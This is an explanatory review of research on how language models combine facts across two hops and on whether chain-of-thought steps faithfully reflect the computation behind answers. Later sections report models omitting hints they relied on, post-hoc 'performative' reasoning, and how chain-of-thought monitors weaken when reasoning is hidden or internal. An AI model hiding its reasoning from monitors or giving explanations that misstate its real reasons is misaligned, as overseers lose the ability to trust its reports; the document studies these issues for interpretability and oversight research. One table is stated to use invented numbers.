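If one matrix works for facts it was not fitted to, the upper layers are applying almost the same conversion to every fact. For single facts, the prediction from layer 5 was nearly perfect, because the lower layers had already found "Showing" and the upper ones only prepared it for output. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, because after layer 5 the model still had to combine Hay with the request for a birthplace.

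Blocking attention confirmed this difference. The model could still recall most single facts without attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8. Blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. Training on "Hay was born in Showing" therefore stores the fact in the lower layers, but the model needs it in the upper layers to answer a two-hop question.

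The researchers then tried to repair the model by training only layers 6 to 8 on the missing second facts. These layers received hidden states instead of words. The hidden states represented the entity and the relation, and were taken from layer 5 during two-hop questions. Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially, even though the model saw no two-hop questions about the missing facts. Since the model already knew these facts, this is direct evidence that it had failed only because it couldn't retrieve them in the upper layers.

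The repair supports both the layer-order and the format explanations, since it put the facts in the right layers and trained those layers to read the bridge. A variant helps separate the two. The researchers trained the upper four layers on the facts using the vectors of the written words, so the facts were in the right layers but in the form of ordinary input. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on Test-IO, but it was only about 4% on Test-OO and fell from over 80% to about 6% on Test-OI. Having the facts in the upper layers was enough when the first hop was well practiced, but otherwise the bridge apparently did not arrive in a form those layers could use. The separation is only partial because the additional training may also have damaged the first hop.

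### Looped networks

A looped network does not need a second copy because it can reuse the layers that hold the first copy. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the lower four and upper four layers shared one set of weights, so each question passed through the same four layers twice. A birthplace that the model learns as a single fact is then available on both passes.

The researchers tested this design on invented symbols and on natural-language questions built from Wikidata:

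| Looped model and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, natural language | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, natural language | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

This is a large improvement over the ordinary eight-layer model, which scored near zero on Test-IO and Test-OO, but it is incomplete, especially when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question. Depth also mattered, since a looped model with only four layers reached about 10% on Test-OO. All the looped models passed through their shared layers just twice, and more passes might help.

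Looping also changed how the model represented the bridge. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the model's inferred bridge at layer 5 and its representation of the written name after layer 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. The shared layers must process both the written "Hay" and the inferred one, so training pushes the two into a similar form.

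Low similarity matters when only the lower layers have learned a fact, because those layers are tuned to written names. The ordinary model answered Test-II perfectly despite low similarity because its upper layers had learned to use the kind of bridge the model produces.

Looping therefore removes the obstacles of layer order and format together, so its success can't show which one matters more. It does show that a model doesn't need to practice using every second fact in a two-hop question, as long as it can reuse the layers that hold the fact. The looped model still got plenty of general practice from hundreds of thousands of other two-hop questions. The result also shows that looping could produce an improvement like GPT-6 Astra's, but not that Astra uses it.

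### More hops need more practice and more layers

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many training questions longer chains require. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The people formed five levels of 100, and every relation led from one level to the next, so any chain of up to four hops from the bottom level had an answer. The training data included all the single facts and a varying number of questions. The researchers counted a task as learned when accuracy on new questions exceeded 80%.

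| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | Not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

Each additional hop required about ten times as many questions. Yao and colleagues call this exponential growth, which fits the results, but they tested only three chain lengths and a few amounts of data, so the exact factor is uncertain. The share of possible questions that a model had to see fell as the chains got longer, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%. The jump from 6.3% to 100% suggests that the models switched from memorizing answers to joining facts, as in the grokking experiments.

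To find out why longer chains need so much data, the researchers fixed the first two relations in the four-hop questions. The models then needed only 20,000 questions, so the amount of data needed seems to depend on the number of possible relation combinations rather than the number of facts to join. But fixing the relations may also have shortened the chain. If the question always asks about the teacher of someone's instructor, the model can learn directly who that person is and skip a step.

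When models learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, they needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, instead of 2 million four-hop questions. Mixing all the questions from the start helped only a little. The early stages of training built the first lookups in the lower layers, and later stages added further lookups above them. Using larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, did not reduce the data needed, and neither did starting from a GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text.

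Longer chains also needed more layers. The researchers trained models with two to five layers on a smaller dataset, giving each task as much data as a 12-layer model had needed:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Activation patching in a 12-layer model showed why. The model made the hops in order, with later hops in higher layers. Replacing a hidden state with one from a question that differed only in its first intermediate person had the largest effect in the first layer. Changing the second intermediate person mattered mainly in layers two and three, and changing later people mattered in still higher layers.

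Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the number of layers must grow. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer? Answer:", the relations come before the name. In their argument, Alice knows the relations and Bob knows only the name. Alice can work out all the hidden states before "Jennifer", since those positions can't receive information from later words. Bob must work out the states at the last four tokens, and he learns about the relations only through attention.

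Each attention head in each layer can give Bob one vector at each of the four positions. If there are L layers with H heads, and each vector has d numbers of p bits, he receives at most 4LHdp bits. This has to be enough to tell apart all the different ways in which a chain of k relations can map people to answers. The researchers construct two relations that can produce at least 1.5ᵏ different mappings, so Bob needs more than k/2 bits. Therefore 4LHdp must be at least k/2, which gives

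L ≥ k / (8pdH)

For a network of fixed width, the required number of layers eventually grows in proportion to the number of hops. But the bound is far too weak to explain why four hops took four or five layers in the experiment. With 768-number vectors, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require even a second layer until a question has more than a million hops.

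The proof also assumes that the name does not affect where the model directs its attention, because otherwise Alice could not prepare the vectors in advance. Yao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but have not proved the result without it. The bound is also a worst-case bound, so some sets of relations may allow shortcuts that need fewer layers. The experiments with shallow models are therefore better evidence of how depth matters in practice.

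### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The fine-tuned models did better when the two invented facts were close together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Llama 3 8B scored above chance when each training document contained both facts about a triplet. Separating the two facts with sentences about the couple's height and hobbies did little harm. Separating them with facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and with facts about ten others, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

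This success is weak evidence that the model made two hops. The researchers point out that the model can learn a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing" when "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document. SOCRATES was built to exclude this kind of shortcut.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning by putting the facts for 11 triplets in the prompt in random order. The model answered some of the two-hop questions directly. This is better evidence because the model could not have learned an association between Russ and Showing beforehand. Its accuracy should be compared with 9%, the rate expected from choosing one of the 11 cities at random.

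Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found much worse results on a similar task. He trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Prompts were about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would give 33.3% accuracy.

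When a prompt stated a birth year directly, all the models trained on 1 trillion tokens found it in at least 99.1% of cases. On the two-hop question, every configuration scored within five points of guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%. A model would get that score by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other wordings and other kinds of fact did not change the overall result.

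Layer order can't easily explain these failures, because the facts are in the prompt, so the model could combine them before it reaches the question. Allen-Zhu argues that ordinary pretraining teaches this skill too slowly, and recommends including simple two-hop examples well before a model has seen 1 trillion tokens. His models received no such examples, so the study does not test whether they would help.

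The two results with facts in the prompt are compatible because the models were trained differently, even though Llama 3 8B and Allen-Zhu's largest models have about the same number of parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's largest models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had also received further training on instructions, while Allen-Zhu tested only base models.

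The tasks differ too. In the Llama experiment, marriage and birthplace are different relations, so the wording of the question helps the model find the right facts. In Allen-Zhu's task, the question closely resembles the sentences that state the other people's birth years, so the model may copy one of those years. The standards of success also differ, since a score of 50% against a guessing rate of 33.3% would probably have counted as some two-hop ability in the Llama experiment.

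Detkov and colleagues tested much larger, more recent models, which answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's result therefore reflects what models had learned from pretraining at the scale of 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, not a limit of transformers.

### What carries over to large pretrained models

The experiments with small models explain the failure most clearly. Training pressure determines whether a model combines facts at all. When a model doesn't combine them, its upper layers may lack the second fact, which is a problem of layer order, or they may be unable to read the bridge entity, which is a problem of format. The three explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear.

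The near-zero scores are unlikely to carry over to large models. In the small models' data, each entity had random relations, and a fact either appeared in two-hop questions or did not. Facts in real text don't divide so cleanly, because predicting the text sometimes requires a fact about an entity that it describes but does not name. Large models probably get a lot of this practice with well-known second facts and very little with obscure ones.

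Fine-tuned models are closer in size and design to the models people use, but they learn the new facts in a short final stage. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* attributes some late or mismatched bridges to this kind of training. The researchers who invented Russ and Hay reply that pretrained and fine-tuned facts share other weaknesses. For example, a model that learns "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", whether it learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers' results are most useful as a warning that a model updated by fine-tuning may repeat a new fact perfectly and use it in written steps, but fail to combine it with another new fact when it answers directly.

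For facts from pretraining, researchers could test the training-pressure explanation on an open model with public training data. For equally well-known facts, they would count how often predicting the text requires the fact as a second hop, with the bridge described but not named. If the explanation is right, the model should answer more two-hop questions correctly when this count is higher, even if the two ends of the chain never appear together. Training only the upper layers on the facts that fail, as in the eight-layer model, would then show whether those layers had lacked those facts.

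## What this implies for trusting step-by-step answers

Writing out the bridge entity lets a model combine facts that it often cannot combine directly. Written steps are therefore useful, but their usefulness does not show that the steps in a particular response led to its answer. A model can write a correct two-step explanation for an answer it reached by association.

### Three claims about one response

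Suppose a model responds to the running example with "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. His spouse was Yoko Ono." It is easy to confuse three claims about this response:

- The answer is right.
- The written steps are right. Lennon did perform the song, and Ono was his wife.
- The steps produced the answer, so a different bridge would have led to a different answer.

Anyone can check the first two claims in an encyclopedia. Checking the third requires an experiment because it concerns faithfulness, which is how closely the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

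A shortcut can make the first two claims true and the third false. Suppose the model associates "Imagine" with "Yoko Ono" so strongly that it would give her name immediately after the question. It first writes the correct bridge, that Lennon performed the song, because it has also learned this fact and explanations in its training text usually have this form. It then writes "Yoko Ono", as it would have done even if the text had named another performer.

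When a model answers before it explains, as in "Yoko Ono, because John Lennon performed Imagine", the explanation can't have influenced the answer, since a token affects only later tokens. Steps written before the answer may or may not have influenced it.

Steps can also be faithful but wrong. If the model writes "The performer of Imagine is Bono. His spouse is Ali Hewson", the false bridge probably produced the false answer, and a reader can see where the mistake occurred. In intermediate cases, a written bridge may add support to an answer that a shortcut already makes likely, much as two routes both supported "Austin" in the Dallas example.

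### When the model needs the steps

The best general reason to trust a model's written steps is that the model fails without them. If it can answer a question only after writing out the steps, writing them must have contributed something to the answer.

This argument can be strong, as with GPT-4o, which scored 7.6% on SOCRATES without written steps and 92.8% with them. If both scores covered the same questions, at least 85 of every 93 correct answers with steps depended on the steps, because the model could have got no more than about 8 of them right without steps. The argument is much weaker for questions with a country as the bridge, where GPT-4o scored 84.5% without steps. Even if it scored 100% with steps, we could be sure only that about 16 of every 100 correct answers depended on them.

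This calculation does not show what in the writing helped. The extra tokens might help regardless of their meaning, and some recent models do benefit from meaningless ones. In Greenblatt's tests, though, Opus 4 with a meaningless count scored far below Opus 4.5 with written reasoning, which was nearly perfect. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the content of the steps matters a great deal for two-hop questions.

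Results on two-hop trivia are harder to apply to planning or other long reasoning. A trivia question has one bridge, which the steps either contain or omit. A plan for a software project involves many decisions. A model may need to write out steps to keep track of the details but still make an important choice in a single forward pass. The steps would then be necessary for the plan as a whole without revealing the reason for that choice. However, long reasoning usually has more stages that depend on one another, so a model may need to write out its steps even more than it does for trivia.

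Models can also get better at answering without steps, as Greenblatt's comparison of GPT-4 with newer models showed. A test of whether a model needs steps therefore applies only to that model and the kind of question tested. A model that fails without steps on newly taught facts, such as those about Russ and Hay, may still succeed on well-known ones.

### Cutting off and exchanging the steps

Researchers can test whether steps matter by interfering with them, as Lanham and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one kind of test, they cut the steps off partway and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after only the first half, it did not need the second half. In another kind, they corrupt a step and check whether the answer changes.

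*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports that the early results varied with the model's size and the task. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the steps with dots, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this did not help the commercial models of the time. This suggests that those models were using the content of the steps, not just the extra computation that more tokens allow.

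Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, made a larger change by giving a model the steps it had written for a different question. They fine-tuned four small models on a logic dataset, then tested them this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they made the same swap in models trained with Coconut, which replaces written steps with vectors that the model feeds back to itself.

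| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before → after exchange | Answers changed | Accuracy with Coconut vectors, before → after exchange | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

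With the wrong written steps, the scores of two models fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. LLaMA 2's starting score of 75.2% is surprisingly high for such an old model, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The steps can clearly change an answer. However, steps from another question may end by naming an option, which the model can copy, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needed each original step. Changing one fact, such as the name of the bridge entity, would be a more precise test.

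### When the answer becomes readable

If researchers can read the final answer from a model's hidden states before it has written its steps, the steps may be an explanation added afterwards. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted each model's final answer from the first part of its steps in three ways:

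- A trained probe combined the hidden states at all the positions so far. Probes that used only one position performed near chance.
- Forced answering cut off the steps and made the model choose an option.
- A monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far and named an option only if the text was sufficient to predict one.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where zero means that the answer could be read from the text as early as from the hidden states. In DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the gap between the two benchmarks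 was much smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern *performative* reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the later text did little to improve the answers. The pattern also depends on model size. On MMLU, the probe began near chance in the smallest model of the DeepSeek-R1 family (1.5 billion parameters) but was accurate early in the largest.

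But the model can still change an answer that researchers can read early. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe became 90% confident in the answer for Python 2, and then the model wrote about the difference between the versions and changed its answer. For an easy question, the steps may be a check that rarely finds an error. The model reconsidered or backtracked about half as often in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045 times per step), which suggests that when the model does so, it is often really uncertain.

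*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) probes the model even earlier, at the last token before the steps begin, using yes-or-no questions. Its probe subtracts the average hidden state of runs that ended in "no" from the average of runs that ended in "yes", then measures how closely a new hidden state points in the resulting direction. The study also steers the model's answers, which matters because a probe alone can show only that the model leans one way before it writes.

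A probe can also detect what the model is about to write rather than its final answer. Suppose the steps in the running example mention Lennon's first wife, Cynthia, before giving Yoko Ono as the answer. The hidden state just before "Cynthia" must contain enough information to produce her name, whatever the final answer is.

Han and colleagues tested this by training separate probes to predict the next candidate a model would name and its final answer. They used artificial puzzles and read the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate in 96.6% of cases, but the final answer in only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Accuracy for the final answer rose mainly just before the model wrote it, from 18.2% sixteen tokens earlier to 85.7% one token earlier.

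When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with reasoning turned on, however, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. This is the opposite of the puzzle result and agrees with Boppana and colleagues' results. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and types of probe.

### Arithmetic and an unused bridge

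*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) asks when models form their answers to short arithmetic problems. For example, if a = 1 + b and b = 2 + 3, a model must find that b is 5 before it can find a. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, concludes that models work out the values while they write the steps.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) retested this conclusion by changing hidden states as well as probing them. When the model answered directly, a probe could identify b with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt. Because this might mean that the model had already computed b, Shalev Merin tested whether it carried the value through the five positions between b's equation and the answer position, by replacing all the hidden states there with states from another problem. The answer followed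 the new value in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, while replacing the states at one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88% to 90%.

The result is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, at least for the value of b on its own. In a comparison where the two problems had different answers, the replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, so the model may sometimes carry part of the answer. The test was also inconclusive when the model wrote out its steps, the case that matters most for faithfulness.

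The same study shows that a readable bridge in a two-hop question can be misleading, because the model may not use it at the position where a probe finds it. Qwen2.5-7B completed prompts that asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located. A probe could identify the country at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 upward, but replacing the entire hidden state there had no effect on the answer. Exchanging only the part that represented the country at an earlier token changed the answer in most cases, so the model did use the bridge, but at that earlier position.

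A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. Shalev Merin changed one digit in a question and compared the resulting hidden states at the end of the prompt. The comparisons showed that these states contained the digit, but an ordinary probe identified it with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. So even if a probe finds no answer before the model writes its steps, the model may already have formed one.

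### Influences that the steps leave out

A model's written steps can affect its answer and still omit an important reason for it. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model normally answers "Yoko Ono", but switches to "Cynthia Lennon" when the prompt mentions that a friend chose Cynthia. If it writes, "John Lennon performed Imagine, and he was married to Cynthia," both statements are true, since she was his first wife. But the steps don't mention the friend's choice, which changed the answer.

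*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used such hints. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time in many of the settings, but substantially more often in others. A low rate is clear evidence that the steps are incomplete. It doesn't show that the steps had no effect on the answer, because the hint may have led the model to write an argument for Cynthia, which then led it to her name.

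Models can also leave influences that nobody planted out of their explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of this when models answered ordinary comparison questions and justified answers they seemed to have reached in another way. Reversing the question provides a check. If a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its explanations supports a false answer.

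A shortcut is harder to detect than a planted hint. The hint is in the prompt, so researchers can remove it or check whether the steps mention it. A shortcut, such as an association between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", is in the model's weights, and the steps can omit it while still giving a complete and correct chain of facts.

### How much weight to give the text

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three explanations for why written steps improve answers. The reasoning may happen in the hidden states, with only part of it appearing in the text. It may happen in the text itself. Or the model may benefit from extra computation of any kind. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations because asking for steps changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

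Wang considers the first explanation the best default. Hidden states can indicate an answer before the text does, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by altering internal features without asking for steps. Wang makes exceptions for tasks in which the text is an essential part of the procedure, such as when a program calculates the answer from the written steps.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends written steps against the more sceptical view. The strongest argument for this defence is that an incomplete explanation can still describe part of the real cause. If a model writes "John Lennon" and then uses that name to identify his wife, the step is informative even if the text does not explain how the model identified Lennon. No short text could describe every calculation in a network with billions of parameters.

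The two sides disagree less about two-hop questions than their papers' titles suggest. A model must represent Lennon in a hidden state before it can write his name, so the information always appears inside the network first. Writing the name can still be essential, because this returns it to the first layer for the second lookup. Wang's preference for studying mainly hidden states is therefore compatible with relying on written steps when a model cannot answer without them. It is much harder to reconcile with treating the steps as a complete record, and the evidence from easy multiple-choice questions also counts against treating them that way.

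Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it is worth having a person or another model read the steps for signs of harmful behavior, but that this opportunity is fragile. Training could, for instance, push models toward steps that hide their reasoning or that people cannot read.

Monitoring a model's written steps works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text, though the steps can be incomplete because a single revealing sentence may be enough. A monitor is therefore more useful for tasks that a model can complete only by writing out its reasoning. If the model can complete a task internally, finding nothing suspicious in the text is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

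### Computing across meaningless tokens

Filler tokens are an extreme case because the visible text contains no reasoning for a monitor to read. Brauer and colleagues placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer in tests of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One set of two-hop questions asked for a letter in a name that the question did not give, such as the last letter in the name of the Indian state of Haryana's capital.

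| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in an unnamed entity's name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The dots seem to help by giving the models more token positions to compute in, not by bringing a late bridge entity back to the first layer as a written name does. When the models added two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the logit lens showed the first number in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the models answered wrongly, the lens still showed both numbers but not the sum, so they had recalled the facts without combining them.

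To test whether the models used this information, Brauer and colleagues took the stored vectors for the dots in one question, which later positions read, and copied them to the dots in another. In questions that added a given number to a recalled fact, the source question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore contained information that the model used, although it usually had enough information elsewhere to avoid switching completely to the source question's answer.

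The researchers also tried to recover the hidden intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens to the dots in the upper half of the layers, subtracted each token's average score across questions, and added up the remaining scores. They then gave the top 50 tokens to a second language model, the judge, to predict the intermediate results. With the best judge, the top two guesses included the right results in 82% to 94% of cases. Without a judge, the top two tokens included them in 35% to 85%.

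This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to check hidden reasoning, but the main figures cover only questions the models answered correctly. The tasks had intermediate results that a word or number could express, and nobody had trained the models to conceal them. Goals and plans may be harder to recover. The method also requires access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

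### Unreadable vectors and old shortcuts

Models that reason in vectors instead of words can carry much more information from one step to the next. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* found that CODI, one such model, uses these vectors for some two-hop arithmetic problems. Blocking the answer position from reading the vectors and their boundary markers reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Swapping early vectors between problems with different intermediate results could also change the answer.

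Whether a longer calculation leaves readable steps depends partly on the arithmetic. CODI's problems repeatedly multiply a number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. If the multiplier is 25, the product leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, so all that matters about the previous number is whether it was odd or even, and the model can discard the rest. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, multiplying by anything except zero preserved all the earlier information. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate results became harder to read or disappeared. A missing step can therefore mean that the step is no longer needed or that the model has failed to maintain it.

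Reasoning in vectors does not prevent shortcuts either. When Zhang and colleagues swapped Coconut's vectors between questions, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were probably finding most answers in another way. They then trained a Coconut version of LLaMA 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, adding to each question a passage about the correct answer that did not identify it as the answer. The model scored close to 100% when the test questions had such passages, but only 13% when they did not. When the passage was about a wrong answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. Without the added passages in training, accuracy stayed slightly above 60% in all three tests.

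The model had learned to choose whatever the passage discussed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors encouraged this, because errors caused by the passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used written steps, to nearly 100% once the vectors were introduced. But the model had also seen more biased examples by then. Comparing it with a model trained for just as long with written steps would show how much the vectors contributed.

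*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the intermediate steps readable. While the model reads a question, a small added component turns hidden states from an upper layer into short written thoughts. Another component compresses each thought into vectors and adds them to the next tokens in a lower layer. In the running example, the model could produce "John Lennon" after reading "Imagine", and the lower layers could then use his name when processing "is".

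With small Qwen2.5 models, this method matched written steps on two versions of a two-hop dataset (54.9% against 54.8%, and 43.1% for both). Coconut scored 33.7% and 32.6%, about the same as answering directly. These results fit the late-hopping explanation but do not guarantee faithfulness, because the model can still read earlier hidden states through attention. Changing "John Lennon" to another name in the intermediate thought would test whether the model relies on it.

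### Checking a single answer

Someone who wants to know whether the steps matter for a particular question can make three checks. They require only the ability to control the prompt and the beginning of the model's response:

1. Ask for the answer alone, and confirm that the model does not reason in writing before it responds.
2. Delete the first relation, then separately delete the head entity. A right answer to either shortened question suggests a shortcut.
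3. Begin the model's response with a false bridge, such as "The performer of Imagine is Bono. Therefore, the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the answer follows the written bridge, it should be Ali Hewson, Bono's wife.

Two controls make the last check more informative. Writing the correct bridge should lead to the correct answer, and mentioning Bono without calling him the performer should have little effect. If that mention does change the answer, the change in the last check may also be due only to his name being in the text.

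The table compares this question with one about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Adele was born. The correct bridge is 1988, which leads to the answer, South Korea. The false bridge is 1992, which leads to Spain. The numbers are invented and show how many of 100 runs gave each answer.

| Test | Imagine question | Adele question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Yoko Ono 90 | South Korea 6 |
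| First relation deleted | Yoko Ono 75 | South Korea 3 |
| Head entity deleted | Yoko Ono 8 | South Korea 4 |
| Correct bridge written | Yoko Ono 99 | South Korea 96 |
| False bridge written | Yoko Ono 62, Ali Hewson 33 | South Korea 2, Spain 94 |
| False bridge's name or year mentioned elsewhere | Yoko Ono 89, Ali Hewson 1 | South Korea 5, Spain 3 |

For the Adele question, the model almost certainly relies on the written year for the second hop, because it rarely answers correctly without the year, and changing the year changes the country. For the Imagine question, the association between the song and Yoko Ono is usually enough to produce the answer. The false bridge changes about a third of the answers, so the model uses the text to some extent, but a correct answer with correct steps would be little evidence of whether the model used those steps or the association.

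A false bridge can also leave the answer unchanged because the model corrects it, for example by writing, "Actually, John Lennon performed Imagine." These responses need to be counted separately, because the model has replaced the bridge instead of ignoring it. Using a plausible error about a less famous entity makes such corrections less likely. If a service doesn't let users write the start of the model's response, they can put the false statement in the question, but this partly tests whether the model accepts users' claims.

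The next table gives a reasonable interpretation of each pattern, inferred from separate studies of shortcuts, hidden states and written steps. It is not an established test. "Right" and "wrong" describe the model's usual answer over repeated runs, and every row assumes that the model answers correctly when it writes its own steps.

| Answer alone | Shortened questions | With a false bridge | What the pattern supports |
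|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Follows the false bridge | The written bridge probably made the second hop possible |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stays right | The writing helps, but perhaps through another step, extra tokens or a correction |
| Right | At least one right | Stays right | A shortcut is probably enough, so correct steps add little evidence |
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | The model may have joined the facts internally, or used a shortcut that the deletions missed |
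| Right | Right or wrong | Follows the false bridge | The text can override the model's direct answer, but either could have produced the original response |
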